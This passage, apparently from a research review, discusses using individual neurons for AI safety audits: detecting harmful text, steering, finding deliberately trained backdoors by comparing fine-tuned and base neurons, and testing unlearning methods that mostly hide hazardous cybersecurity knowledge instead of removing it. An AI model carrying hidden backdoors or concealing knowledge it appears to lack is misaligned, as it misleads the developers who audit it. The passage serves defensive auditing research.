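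*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and a readout of the vector each neuron adds. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

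An auditor also used neurons to find behaviours, including backdoors, that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model to find the neurons behind the new behaviour. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied on the models' wrong answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

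Some of the features that trained tools find may largely match individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies many transcoder features that track a single neuron in what activates them, how strongly they fire and what they add to the output. If an auditor's latent closely follows one neuron, she could report the neuron's number so that others can try to reproduce the finding without training a dictionary. This won't help with latents that combine many neurons.

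An audit of neurons has no tool seed, stopping rule or tool checkpoint to report, but the auditor still makes choices. A large model has so many neurons that the auditor or an AI agent has to choose which to examine, and another agent run might choose different ones. The text used to find a neuron's strongest activations affects what the neuron appears to mean, and a detector built from neurons needs a threshold. The result also depends on the target snapshot, because further training can change a neuron's weights while its number stays the same. If the developer pretrained the model again from another seed, there would be no reason to expect neuron 2,760 to be related to the name John.
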